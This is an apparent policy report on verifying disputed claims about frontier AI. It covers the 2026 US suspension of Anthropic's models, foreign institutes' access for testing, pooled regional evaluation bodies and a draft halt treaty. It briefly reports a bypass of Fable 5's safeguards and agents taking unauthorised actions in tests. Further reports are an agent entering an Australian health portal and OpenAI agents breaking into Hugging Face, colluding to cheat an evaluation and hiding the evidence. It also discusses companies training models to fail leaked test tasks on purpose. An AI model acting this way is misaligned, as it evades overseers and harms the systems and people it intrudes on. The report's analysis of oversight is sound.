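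Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that he cited "significant progress" in a second letter and let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". There were about 100 of them, all American. He kept the restrictions on Fable 5, although it had more safeguards, presumably because anyone could buy access to it. On 30 June he lifted the order entirely, and Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait while Anthropic negotiated with the government over their access to Mythos 5.

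### An accusation that few people could read

Both sides accepted that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, but they disagreed about how dangerous this was. Officials feared that users could bypass the safeguards and use the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for Mythos. Mayer Brown, relying on press reports, says the allegation covered previously unknown flaws and working code to exploit them. The government published neither the Amazon report nor a technical case of its own. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), an official confirmed the day after the order that the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

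Anthropic gave a very different account. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only "verbal evidence" of a narrow weakness. Anthropic had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 identified a few minor, already known flaws. By 30 June, after reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, it added that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and Anthropic said that every other model it tried could do so too.

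Anthropic had strong reasons to play the problem down, since it had recently filed to sell shares to the public and investors valued it at more than $900 billion. A foreign ministry had to allow for self-interest in Anthropic's account, as it would in an accuser's.

The best outside witness was Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and set up Microsoft's programme for paying outsiders who report flaws. Anthropic had privately shown her the Amazon paper, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. She wrote that the researchers had used software with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Her account supports Anthropic on the main factual point. She had the right expertise, but the accused company had chosen her.

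She was one of 42 security specialists who signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the order. They argued that other models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, had similar abilities. Many of the signers knew this from daily use, so their agreement was useful evidence. The other 41 signatures added no evidence about the contents of the Amazon paper, because those signers had apparently not read it.

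Goldman's advice to look at interests also helps in judging the accusers. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service and works with it in Glasswing, so it had a commercial reason to keep quiet about the weakness. The US government was shutting down a leading American product, which seems to go against its own interest, but it had been in a dispute with Anthropic for months. The Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic claimed in court that this was retaliation for its refusal to relax limits on military uses of its models.

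An accusation from a hostile government deserves less weight, and the feud between Washington and the company could make a large difference here. Suppose a foreign ministry initially sees a 10% chance that the weakness was seriously dangerous, and a 60% chance that Washington would issue such an order if it was. If Washington and the company were on good terms, the ministry might put the chance of an order at 5% if the weakness was not seriously dangerous, and the order would raise its estimate of serious danger to 57%. If hostility raises that 5% to 20%, the order would raise the estimate to only 25%.

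The government was also cautious with OpenAI, which it was not fighting in court, and this suggests that hostility toward Anthropic was not the only reason for the order. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners. However, the government made this request before release, whereas it ordered Anthropic to stop after release, and OpenAI already knew what a refusal might bring.

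### What Anthropic changed

Before the withdrawal, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked more harmless requests in ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. That judgement is second-hand and comes from the company it favours. If CAISI did think the old safeguards were strong, that weakens the case for the original order.

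Anthropic also promised the government four things:

- earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, so that officials could test them before release;
- prompt notice of serious weaknesses and patterns of misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- help in developing a common safety standard for the industry.

When Lutnick sent his second letter, it was unclear to Wingrove and Metz which steps had satisfied the government. Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, had met Lutnick. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stayed out of the talks to reduce friction.

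The withdrawal is therefore weak evidence of who was right. Officials would have lifted the order if the weakness was dangerous and Anthropic had repaired it, but they might also have lifted it if the weakness was minor, either because they had won concessions or because American companies and agencies wanted the models back. Later inspections in Iraq had shown that the accusation against it was false, but other governments had no good reason to treat this reversal as similar proof.

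### What another government could have checked

Between 12 and 30 June, no foreign government could buy access to either model to test the accusation. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before the shutdown, so a team that tested it quickly might have kept some results. Britain was better placed because its AI Security Institute was one of several bodies, including the US government and private testers, that together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

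According to Anthropic, none of these testers found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. But not finding one is weak evidence that none exists, and the Amazon researchers were reporting something narrower. The British results were compatible with both Anthropic's account and the Amazon researchers'.

A government could have tested one part of Anthropic's defence without Fable 5. The company claimed that other models could find the same flaws, and some of those models, such as GPT-5.5, stayed on sale throughout. To check this, a national cybersecurity agency needed only the list of flaws and the code that contained them. Washington could have shared that list while keeping the bypass secret. This would have given attackers no new information if the flaws were already public, but if any were new, officials had a good reason to wait until someone had repaired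 them.

A successful test of this kind could have shown that what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5 was ordinary, but not whether the same technique would work for more dangerous tasks. Only someone with access to the model could find that out, and during those 18 days access depended on the two parties to the dispute.

No account of the decision suggests that Washington consulted its allies first. Amazon or another American company raised the concern with senior officials, who then held talks with Anthropic. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian, France, soon after the order, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts at the G7 to negotiate a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries access to the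 most advanced models.

Officials from national AI safety institutes, who would advise their governments on an AI finding, were unhappy with the US order. At a meeting in Seoul in July, they asked to see relevant American information before Washington took similar action again. *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says* (Yoo, 2026) cites Kim Myuhng-joo, the head of South Korea's institute, for this account. Kim also saw growing concern that tighter American and Chinese controls would leave other countries at a strategic disadvantage.

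### Who received the Mythos models

Anthropic controlled access to Mythos before Washington did. In April it chose 12 American technology companies as its closest partners and gave access to about 40 other organisations, which it did not name. By early June, around 200 organisations had access.

Britain's institute received the April preview and published its results within about a week of the announcement. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The institute cautioned in April that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version, which the institute tested in May, succeeded in six of ten attempts. That version also completed a second exercise that no model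 had solved before.

European Union countries had almost no access to Mythos. Of the eight national cybersecurity agencies Politico contacted in April, only Germany's was in talks with Anthropic, and it had not tested the model. In The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, Laura Caroli, a researcher who helped draft the EU's AI Act, explains that the Act's binding duties did not apply to Mythos because Anthropic had not put it on the European market. Britain got access without such a law, through its skilled testers and its relationship with Anthropic.

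After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. After the June order, ENISA learnt that it would not get access. Talks resumed when the restrictions ended, and on 10 September the European Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release*, 2026). By then Anthropic had released a successor, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have.

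| Model | Released to selected partners | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Tested it and published results in April and May | No access; Anthropic offered to admit it in late May |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | Tested the safeguards of Fable 5, the public version, before launch | Lost its invitation in June; testing by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | No access before release | No access |

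OpenAI was more open with both ENISA and the British institute at that point. *UE obține acces la Mythos 5, cel mai puternic model AI* (Sfrijan, 2026) reports that ENISA already had access to OpenAI's strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra. The British institute had tested Astra before its public release.

### Why Britain did not get Mythos 5.1

In early September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, although comparable American organisations had received it. The newspaper called this the first time that anyone had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision. That month the institute wrote in a letter that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model.

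The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* gives competing explanations for the decision. British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, called the decision "just the start of what is to come". He thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. A British-led network of testers relying on early access to American models could then look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

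Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain was denied access to Mythos 5.1 because it regulates online speech. This explains little, since Anthropic had withheld the model from all foreign organisations, including ENISA. A Cabinet Office spokesperson, quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, said that the institute had tested Astra only a week earlier and still worked with Anthropic, which suggests that the company may have made a decision about just this one model.

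Two other critics were less concerned with the motive. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, argued that the British institute has more capacity than CAISI, so excluding it makes testing worse for everyone. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute has "no teeth" if it relies on companies to volunteer their models.

Later events made it less likely that the decision was a one-off. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies to keep their new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed the models. A senior American official justified the request to Politico by saying that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model (Kelly,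 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*).

If the official was right, the policy might also explain Mythos 5.1, though nobody has confirmed that Washington made a similar request then. Britain's test of Astra in early September is consistent with the official's account, since the Americans may have finished their own review first. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, despite requests from organisations on both left and right. Without the framework, outsiders could not check whether the request followed a standing rule.

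On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Telegraph reported that he had lobbied for this. He credited talks with the US government and the companies, including a gathering that King Charles hosted in Scotland. He named only one of the models under test, Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

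When asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", although he was very confident that the institute could test the latest models. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) describes the announcement as a reversal of the White House's position. Britain recovered its access through diplomacy, so another American decision could end it.

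### Testing by permission

This limits the value of a British second opinion to a dependent state. In a dispute over an American model, the state would most want to hear from a tester outside the United States, but the developer could refuse to supply the model, and Washington could ask it to refuse. Pooled testing by several countries' institutes would have the same weakness.

An institute in this position also has a reason to soften its criticism. There is little sign that Britain's has done so. In August it published findings that agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. But outsiders cannot see what it might have left out to protect a relationship.

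Chinese developers who release their models' weights cannot later take them back from testers. Evaluators in any country can therefore freely document weaknesses in those models, but they need consent to examine the strongest American ones before release. Even if every laboratory judged fairly, the published evidence could be lopsided, as tips to the IAEA can be when only a few states supply them.

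Once a company sells a model to the public, a government can pay for access and test it. A state that tests Fable this way can learn how well its safeguards hold, but it learns much less about what the underlying model could do without them. For that it needs special access, like the access Anthropic gave its Mythos partners, or results from someone who has it.

A legal right to test models, like the EU AI Office's, would help, but its reach depends on where the company sells. A developer could keep a restricted model off the European market, as Anthropic did with the April preview, although the EU's guidelines can also cover some models used only inside a company. A smaller country that passed the same law would have less leverage, because losing its customers would cost the developer little.

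Governments sometimes depend on developers to tell them about incidents on government systems. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but Australia learnt of this only in September, from OpenAI. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that Narayan cited an incident with an OpenAI agent on an Australian government website in his October speech, and that Britain will draw up procedures for responding to such cases.

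## Pooled regional assessment: the EU Satellite Centre and the AI evaluation networks

A state without satellites or AI testers can stop relying on an accuser's account by joining a pooled assessment, in which several states own and staff an organisation that collects, tests or analyses evidence for all of them. European governments have pooled satellite images in this way for more than thirty years, and some governments now want a similar arrangement for AI.

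### Why Europe shares a satellite centre

European troops in the 1991 Gulf War relied on American satellites to see the battlefield. Pierre Joxe, the French defence minister, said afterwards that his forces would have been nearly blind without American intelligence. That year the Western European Union, a defence alliance of nine states, decided to set up its own centre for analysing satellite images. It chose Torrejón, an air base near Madrid, as the site, and the EU took over the centre in 2002.

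The centre has never owned a satellite, so it buys or borrows images for its analysts to interpret. Europeans founded it to depend less on the United States, but in 2011, twenty years after the Gulf War, only 8% of its data came from European providers, according to its annual report for 2025. American companies sold the sharpest commercial images at that time.

States that depend on American companies can also end up depending on the US government. In October 2001 the government bought exclusive rights to the Ikonos satellite's images of Afghanistan, so nobody else could buy them during the bombing. In March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to American commercial satellite images for several days.

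By 2025 the centre was getting about 80% of its data from European providers. It uses commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, the EU's own Sentinel satellites, and member governments' satellites. Spain opened its PAZ satellite system to the centre in 2024, and the centre is working on similar arrangements with France, Luxembourg, Germany and Italy. The EU may also pay for its own constellation of sharper satellites. In *As EU raises its military space profile*, de Selding expects that decision to come with the 2028–2034 space budget.

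At the end of 2025 the EU Satellite Centre had 152 staff and 20 experts on loan from nine member states, or between six and seven people for each of the EU's 27 members. They produced 6,384 reports and other products that year, using commercial images that covered an area slightly larger than Ukraine. Member states pay most of the budget in proportion to national income. The centre's planned spending rose by about 11% in 2025, and members' contributions rose by almost 14%.

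Any member government can ask the centre a question, as can the EU's foreign policy chief, its diplomatic service, its intelligence analysts and its military missions. The member states and the diplomatic service agree on priorities each year, and a committee of national ambassadors supervises the work. The centre sends its products to every member state, so Malta receives the same analysis as France.

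The right to ask questions matters at least as much as the images. In 2003 Powell selected both the places and the photographs that he showed the six undecided members of the Security Council. A member of the centre can choose the place and date, and can ask for another image if the first is unclear. The centre also trains members' staff to interpret images, including those of nuclear sites.

### What the shared images settled

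All fifteen EU members owned the centre during the Iraq crisis, but they did not reach a common view. Britain, Spain, Italy, Denmark and Portugal sided with Washington, while France, Germany and Belgium opposed the war. No government is known to have used the centre's analysis in its public case.

Satellite images could not have tested the Niger letters or shown what the aluminium tubes were for. They could have helped check Curveball's claims about trailers, but Powell did not tell the Council which building Curveball meant, so analysts in Torrejón did not know where to look. German intelligence knew the site, but co-owning the centre did not oblige Germany to share that information.

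The centre's members also disagreed about Russia's intentions before it invaded Ukraine. Any of them could have asked the centre about the Russian camps, but France and Germany misjudged what Putin intended to do, and governments can make that mistake even when they share the same images.

Libya shows more clearly what pooling can add. An EU naval mission, Operation IRINI, has monitored the UN arms embargo there since 2020, and in 2025 it received 1,025 of the centre's products, about a sixth of the total. Early on, Turkey and the Tripoli government it was arming complained that ships would catch weapons sent by sea, as Turkey's were, but miss those that reached their rival, Khalifa Haftar, by air and land. Satellites can watch airfields and desert roads as well as ports, and the mission has reported suspicious flights and ships to UN experts. The complaints continued, but this wider coverage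 partly remedies the problem in the Iran case, where the Agency could check every tip it received but had no say in which countries the tips concerned.

The centre might also help to find unlisted data centres. In 2024 it began to build its own AI tools, and its analysts can now search a collection of images for anything that resembles an aircraft hangar. They might be able to search for rows of cooling units in the same way.

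### The regional and international AI bodies

Pooled AI testing is much less developed. The EU AI Office is the closest equivalent to the Satellite Centre, because 27 states share it and it can legally demand information from developers. Its start-up budget of €46.5 million is about €1.7 million per member state. Other regions have mostly agreed to cooperate but are not yet paying for testers.

| Body | Members | Money | Staff | Access to closed frontier models | Joint tests published |
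|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN AI Safety Network | The 11 states of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc | No figure | No figure | None known | None known |
| Africa AI Council | Set up by Smart Africa, an alliance of about 40 governments | No figure for testing | No figure | None known | None known |
| International network of AI safety institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Over $11m pledged in 2024, for research on AI-generated content | Each member's own | Through individual members, mainly Britain and the US | Three exercises by July 2025 |
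| UN scientific panel | 40 scientists | No figure | No figure | None known | None; it publishes assessments |

ASEAN's leaders agreed to create an AI safety network at their Kuala Lumpur summit in October 2025, and Malaysia offered to host it. Singapore has the most testing experience in the region. In late 2024 its government ran an exercise in which several hundred people from nine Asian countries tried to get biased answers from four models, partly in their own languages. American laboratories would struggle to do this work because the testers have to recognise Thai or Indonesian stereotypes. But a conditional halt would depend on models' abilities in cyberattack, biology or self-improvement, and knowing local languages helps little in measuring those.

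The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. In April 2025, governments meeting in Kigali endorsed an Africa AI Council and set a $60 billion goal for an AI fund. The fund is for computing, skills and businesses, and no African body has a budget for testing frontier models. Kenya belongs to the international network and has taken part in its exercises, which is the closest any African government has come to joint testing.

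That international network grew out of a May 2024 summit in Seoul, where leaders promised to encourage cooperation between their institutes. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published their declaration. The network's members first met that November in San Francisco, under an American chair. They reported on a trial in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes all tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download, and found that small differences in method could change the scores.

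This finding matters more to a dependent state than the scores do. If Washington and Beijing published different results for the same model, a foreign ministry might conclude that one was lying, when they might only have given the model different instructions or a different number of attempts. The network's next exercise, which Singapore led, tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Farsi and Telugu. In the third exercise, in July 2025, members studied how to test AI agents and were more interested in the methods than in the models' results.

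The network has not published a joint pre-release test of a closed frontier model. Smaller groups have run such tests, such as the American and British institutes, which together tested versions of Claude and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. A country such as Kenya can therefore help design the network's methods while having no part in producing the results that would matter most to a halt.

### The UN panel and its brief

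The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Arab News' *UN panel aims for ‘human control’ of AI* (2026) reported in February that the Assembly had confirmed the panel's 40 members. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Members serve as individuals, no more than two may share a nationality, and the panel does not cover military uses of AI. In its preliminary report of July 2026, the panel described its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). Its members record where scientists agree and disagree but do not prescribe policy.

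The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first thematic brief on 21 September. It concerns an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two possible explanations. The default one is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not find the uncertainty reassuring.

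The remedy depends on why a system fails. The UN panel's scientists, quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, explain that greater competence helps a system that errs through ignorance but makes the problem worse if the system is competently pursuing the wrong goal. They put the Hugging Face agents in the second group because the agents worked together to cheat on an evaluation and hide the evidence.

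The UN panel relied on facts collected by others. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, the panel's brief describes about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, had published the same figures in August after its own investigation. Most of the records of what the agents did came from OpenAI's systems. A government should therefore count the METR and UN panel reports as two expert readings of one body of evidence.

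The panel's forty scientists, who come from every region, are still useful as readers of evidence. Goldman's novice looks for experts whom neither side selected, and a foreign ministry in Nairobi or Montevideo could consult the panel's brief without asking Washington or Beijing. The panel's main weakness for a halt decision is speed. It published ten weeks after the July attack, although the attack was already public and nobody denied it. A dispute over a hidden model would be harder to assess, and the panel cannot demand access to one. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has asked AI companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel, according to the Emirati news agency WAM (2026), but they are free to ignore him.

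The panel also needs to keep its reputation for neutrality. Its co-chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was among some 400 scientists from 34 countries who signed an open letter in October. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that they wanted independent oversight and wanted frontier models to be isolated from outside networks at first. Bengio may be right, but a government accused based on the panel's work could cite the letter as evidence that a co-chair had already taken a position. Yann LeCun, another leading researcher, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures.

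### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

On the day the brief came out, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission supported it, according to the list of names and the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The call stayed open for others to join, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission a day later, so one more country had presumably signed.

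In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and to ensure that "countries across all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when a capability threshold is crossed.

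The request for trusted evaluation is the one most relevant to dependent states, and it is vague. A government could claim to have met it by sending its test results to Kenya. It could also mean that Kenyan evaluators take part in the tests, or that a region runs its own. The leaders did not say who must trust the evaluation or who would decide that a threshold had been crossed, although their proposed institution could not convene anyone until that was decided. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the statement is not binding and creates neither an agency nor a testing regime.

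Eleven of the 20 countries at launch were European. Kenya and South Africa were the only African signatories, Singapore was the only one from East or Southeast Asia, and none came from Latin America. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said AI risks cross borders and so require cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. In the same week, President Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Only half of the international network's ten members had signed, namely Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. The American and British institutes have tested the most closed models, but their governments had not signed. The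 signatories would therefore have to build much of the trusted evaluation themselves or obtain it from governments outside the appeal.

### What a shared institute would cost

Britain's AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of what a capable institute costs. Before the October 2026 increase, it reported an annual budget of £66 million and over 100 technical staff. That is about £660,000 per technical employee, including computing, research grants and all other spending. The true cost is higher because the institute can also use national supercomputers funded outside this budget.

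Let B be the yearly budget of a national institute, n the number of states that share it, o the extra cost of running it jointly, and c the cost to each state of a small team at home that can interpret the results. With equal shares, each state pays

B × (1 + o) / n + c

If ten states shared an institute the size of Britain's, and joint management, translation and secure communications added 20% to its £66 million annual cost, each would pay £7.9 million a year. Keeping five staff at home would cost each state another £750,000, bringing its total to about £8.7 million, or 13% of the cost of going alone.

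| Arrangement | Yearly cost to each state | What the ten states get |
|---|---|---|
| Each runs a British-sized institute | £66m | Ten strong assessments |
| All share one such institute | £8.7m | One strong assessment |
| All share two, which work and report separately | £16.6m | Two strong assessments |
| Each runs an institute of Singapore's size | About £5.8m | Ten assessments by very small teams |

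The last row uses a figure of about S$10 million a year for Singapore. At the British ratio, that would pay for about nine technical staff, who could hardly cover cyberattack, biology and self-improvement at once. Ten states spending this much each would together spend £58 million, not far below the British budget. Canada gave its institute C$50 million over five years, a similar amount per year. Small institutes together spend enough to do serious work, but they do not pool the money.

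Pooling also makes governments' judgments less independent. If ten governments vote for a halt because one shared institute found that a model had crossed the threshold, an eleventh government should count their votes as one piece of evidence. Funding two separate teams would reduce this problem for about a quarter of the cost of a national institute. The teams would need to use different tasks and methods, and neither could see the other's results until both had finished. Their findings would still be partly dependent if both had to use the same version of the model, supplied by the same company.

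The Satellite Centre charges its members according to national income, so poor members pay less than they would under equal shares. Under that rule, Indonesia, which produces more than a third of ASEAN's output, would pay roughly £28 million of a £79 million budget, and Laos perhaps £300,000. But ASEAN states have traditionally contributed equal amounts to their common secretariat, which limits each contribution to what the poorest member can afford. If Laos could pay no more than £1 million, eleven equal shares would come to £11 million, enough for about 17 technical staff at the British ratio.

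### When a pool cannot get the model

The most likely failure is that a well-funded institute has no models to test. This might have happened to Britain's institute if the United States had not changed its policy, a change NDTV Profit reported in October 2026 in *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. A regional body in Africa or Southeast Asia would start with less expertise than Britain's institute to offer in return for access.

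A regional bloc might offer developers more customers. If ASEAN, with almost 700 million people, made testing a condition of sale, a developer would find that harder to ignore than a single small country's law. Regions that host data centres for foreign companies could also make testing a condition of their permits. Neither condition would cover a model that a company keeps for internal use in its own country.

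A legal duty to submit models for testing would also make refusals more informative. At present a developer may refuse foreign testers because its government told it to, or because it is busy. If developers of dangerous and harmless models are equally likely to refuse, the likelihood ratio is 1 and a refusal gives no evidence about whether a model is dangerous. Suppose that under the duty, developers of dangerous models refuse 60% of the time and the others 10%. The ratio is then 6, and a state that initially put the probability of danger at 20% would raise it to 60% after a refusal, without running any tests. The IAEA can already treat a locked building as evidence in this way.

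Meanwhile a new institute could practise on open-weight models, which are a few months behind the frontier. Governments could compare its published scores with those of other laboratories. By the time a finding was disputed, the institute would have the track record that Goldman recommends looking for.

### When one government pays for it

A great power could also pay for the pooled institute, or supply its computers, and then expect a say in what it tests. The American institute, which first chaired the international network, shows how quickly a government can redirect a technical body. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'* describes how the Commerce Department renamed it CAISI in 2025 and told it to assess American and "adversary" systems. Staff had earlier been encouraged to work on tools that would expand America's global position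 in AI. The network has since changed its name and given Britain the coordinating role.

A contributor's withdrawal can do as much damage as interference. The United States was the World Health Organization's largest funder when it announced in January 2025 that it would leave, and the WHO then cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth. A regional AI institute could cap any one contributor at, say, a quarter of the budget, collect contributions several years ahead, and hold a reserve. With the £79 million budget above, losing a contributor at the cap would still leave £59 million. The institute should also own some of its hardware, because a government that lends computing time can see what the institute is running and stop it.

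A cap does not help if most members depend on the same power for trade or defence, because the pool's assessments would then reflect their shared bias. Including states from both camps protects better against this, though it makes the next kind of failure more likely.

### When the members disagree

ASEAN decides by consensus. In 2012 its foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint communiqué for the first time in the bloc's history, because Cambodia, which was in the chair and close to China, would not accept the wording that the Philippines and Vietnam wanted on the South China Sea. An institute that needed every member's approval to publish a result about a Chinese or American model would face the same obstacle.

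The simplest protection is to let the evaluators publish without a vote. The Satellite Centre delivers its analysis, and 27 governments draw their own conclusions. The data centre of the nuclear test-ban network also leaves the conclusions to governments. Because the Satellite Centre does not have to produce a common verdict, it could keep working during the dispute over Iraq. An AI institute could likewise publish the score, the method and any dissent among its testers, and leave member states to decide on a halt.

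Even with published scores, members would argue about how testers set up a model that scored just above the threshold, because the result would depend heavily on the setup. They could agree on the settings before anyone knows which country's model will be tested next. That would make the swap test for partisanship easier to apply, because a member that wanted different settings for a particular model would have to explain why.

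### When secrets leak

A pool that examines unreleased models will hold commercial secrets and sometimes dangerous instructions, and each member that receives them is another place they could leak from. If the pool copies its full results to ten member governments, and each has an independent 5% chance of leaking them in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Keeping the results in one office with the same risk would lower that chance to 5%.

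Under a halt agreement, a company that obtained leaked test questions could train its model to fail exactly those tasks, since it would want a low score rather than the high one companies normally seek. The institute would then report in good faith that the model was safe.

The institute can reduce the danger by keeping the material on site. Members' testers would work there, see the raw results and take home only the scores and their own judgement. Several small groups could each write part of the tasks, so that no one person could give away the whole test. Before testing, the institute could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the task file, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Members could later confirm that nobody had altered the tasks, without having seen them in advance.

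Fear of leaks can damage intelligence sharing even if nothing leaks. After police raided Austria's domestic intelligence agency in 2018, other European services cut back on what they shared with it. Austria kept its seat in the joint arrangements but learnt less from them. The same could happen to an AI institute with members from rival camps, since developers would hold back the material they least wanted a rival to see. Letting each developer object to a fixed number of individual testers might reassure them without excluding whole countries. The IAEA similarly lets states refuse particular inspectors. Iran used that right in 2023 to bar several experienced inspectors, so the limit would matter.

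## A draft halt treaty verified by the United States and China

Pooled institutes would give dependent states an assessment of the evidence that neither great power controls. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) instead sets out a draft halt treaty under which the United States and China would check each other and, between them, everyone else. All four writers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, would kill everyone if anyone built it with today's methods.

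No government has adopted the draft, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. But its fifteen articles specify who would hold the evidence and who would decide, which the Call for Control of September 2026 left open.

### A cap with a conditional part

Most of the draft is a cap on computing power. From the first day, it would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 operations, or basic arithmetic steps. DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times that. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission, and smaller ones would not. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could reach the lower threshold in roughly a week.

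Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training by what the resulting system can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training. They also argue against waiting until a dangerous ability appears, because governments would then have to control everyone who runs the model as well as everyone who trains one. This argument applies to conditional halts in general, and it is strong if abilities arrive in sudden jumps but weaker if evaluators can see them coming over several generations of models.

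One clause works like a conditional halt. An international technical body would monitor the training runs that need permission, and could order a pause if it saw "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". Someone would then have to judge what counts as worrisome, based on a model that only a few inspectors had examined.

### What an ordinary member could see and do

The draft has two governing bodies. The Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. It appoints and can dismiss the director-general of the technical body, and it sets and pays for the budget. Both members must agree to any decision, and either can veto the technical body's decisions. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board can decide by majority.

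Other members have no vote on the Council, but it may invite some of them to a debate and show them sensitive information for that debate. Their role in the main decisions would be as follows.

| Matter | What an ordinary member can do | What it would see | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mid-sized training run on its own soil | Apply, and hand over the code and data | Its own run | An American and a Chinese inspector, either of whom can refuse |
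| The boundary of banned research | Send a representative to the division that draws it | That division's work | The technical body, subject to either power's veto |
| A challenge inspection of a suspected site | Request one | No stated right to the results | The United States and China, by agreement |
| Tests of another member's model | Nothing | Perhaps a list of the tests and a summary of the results | The technical body, subject to either power's veto |
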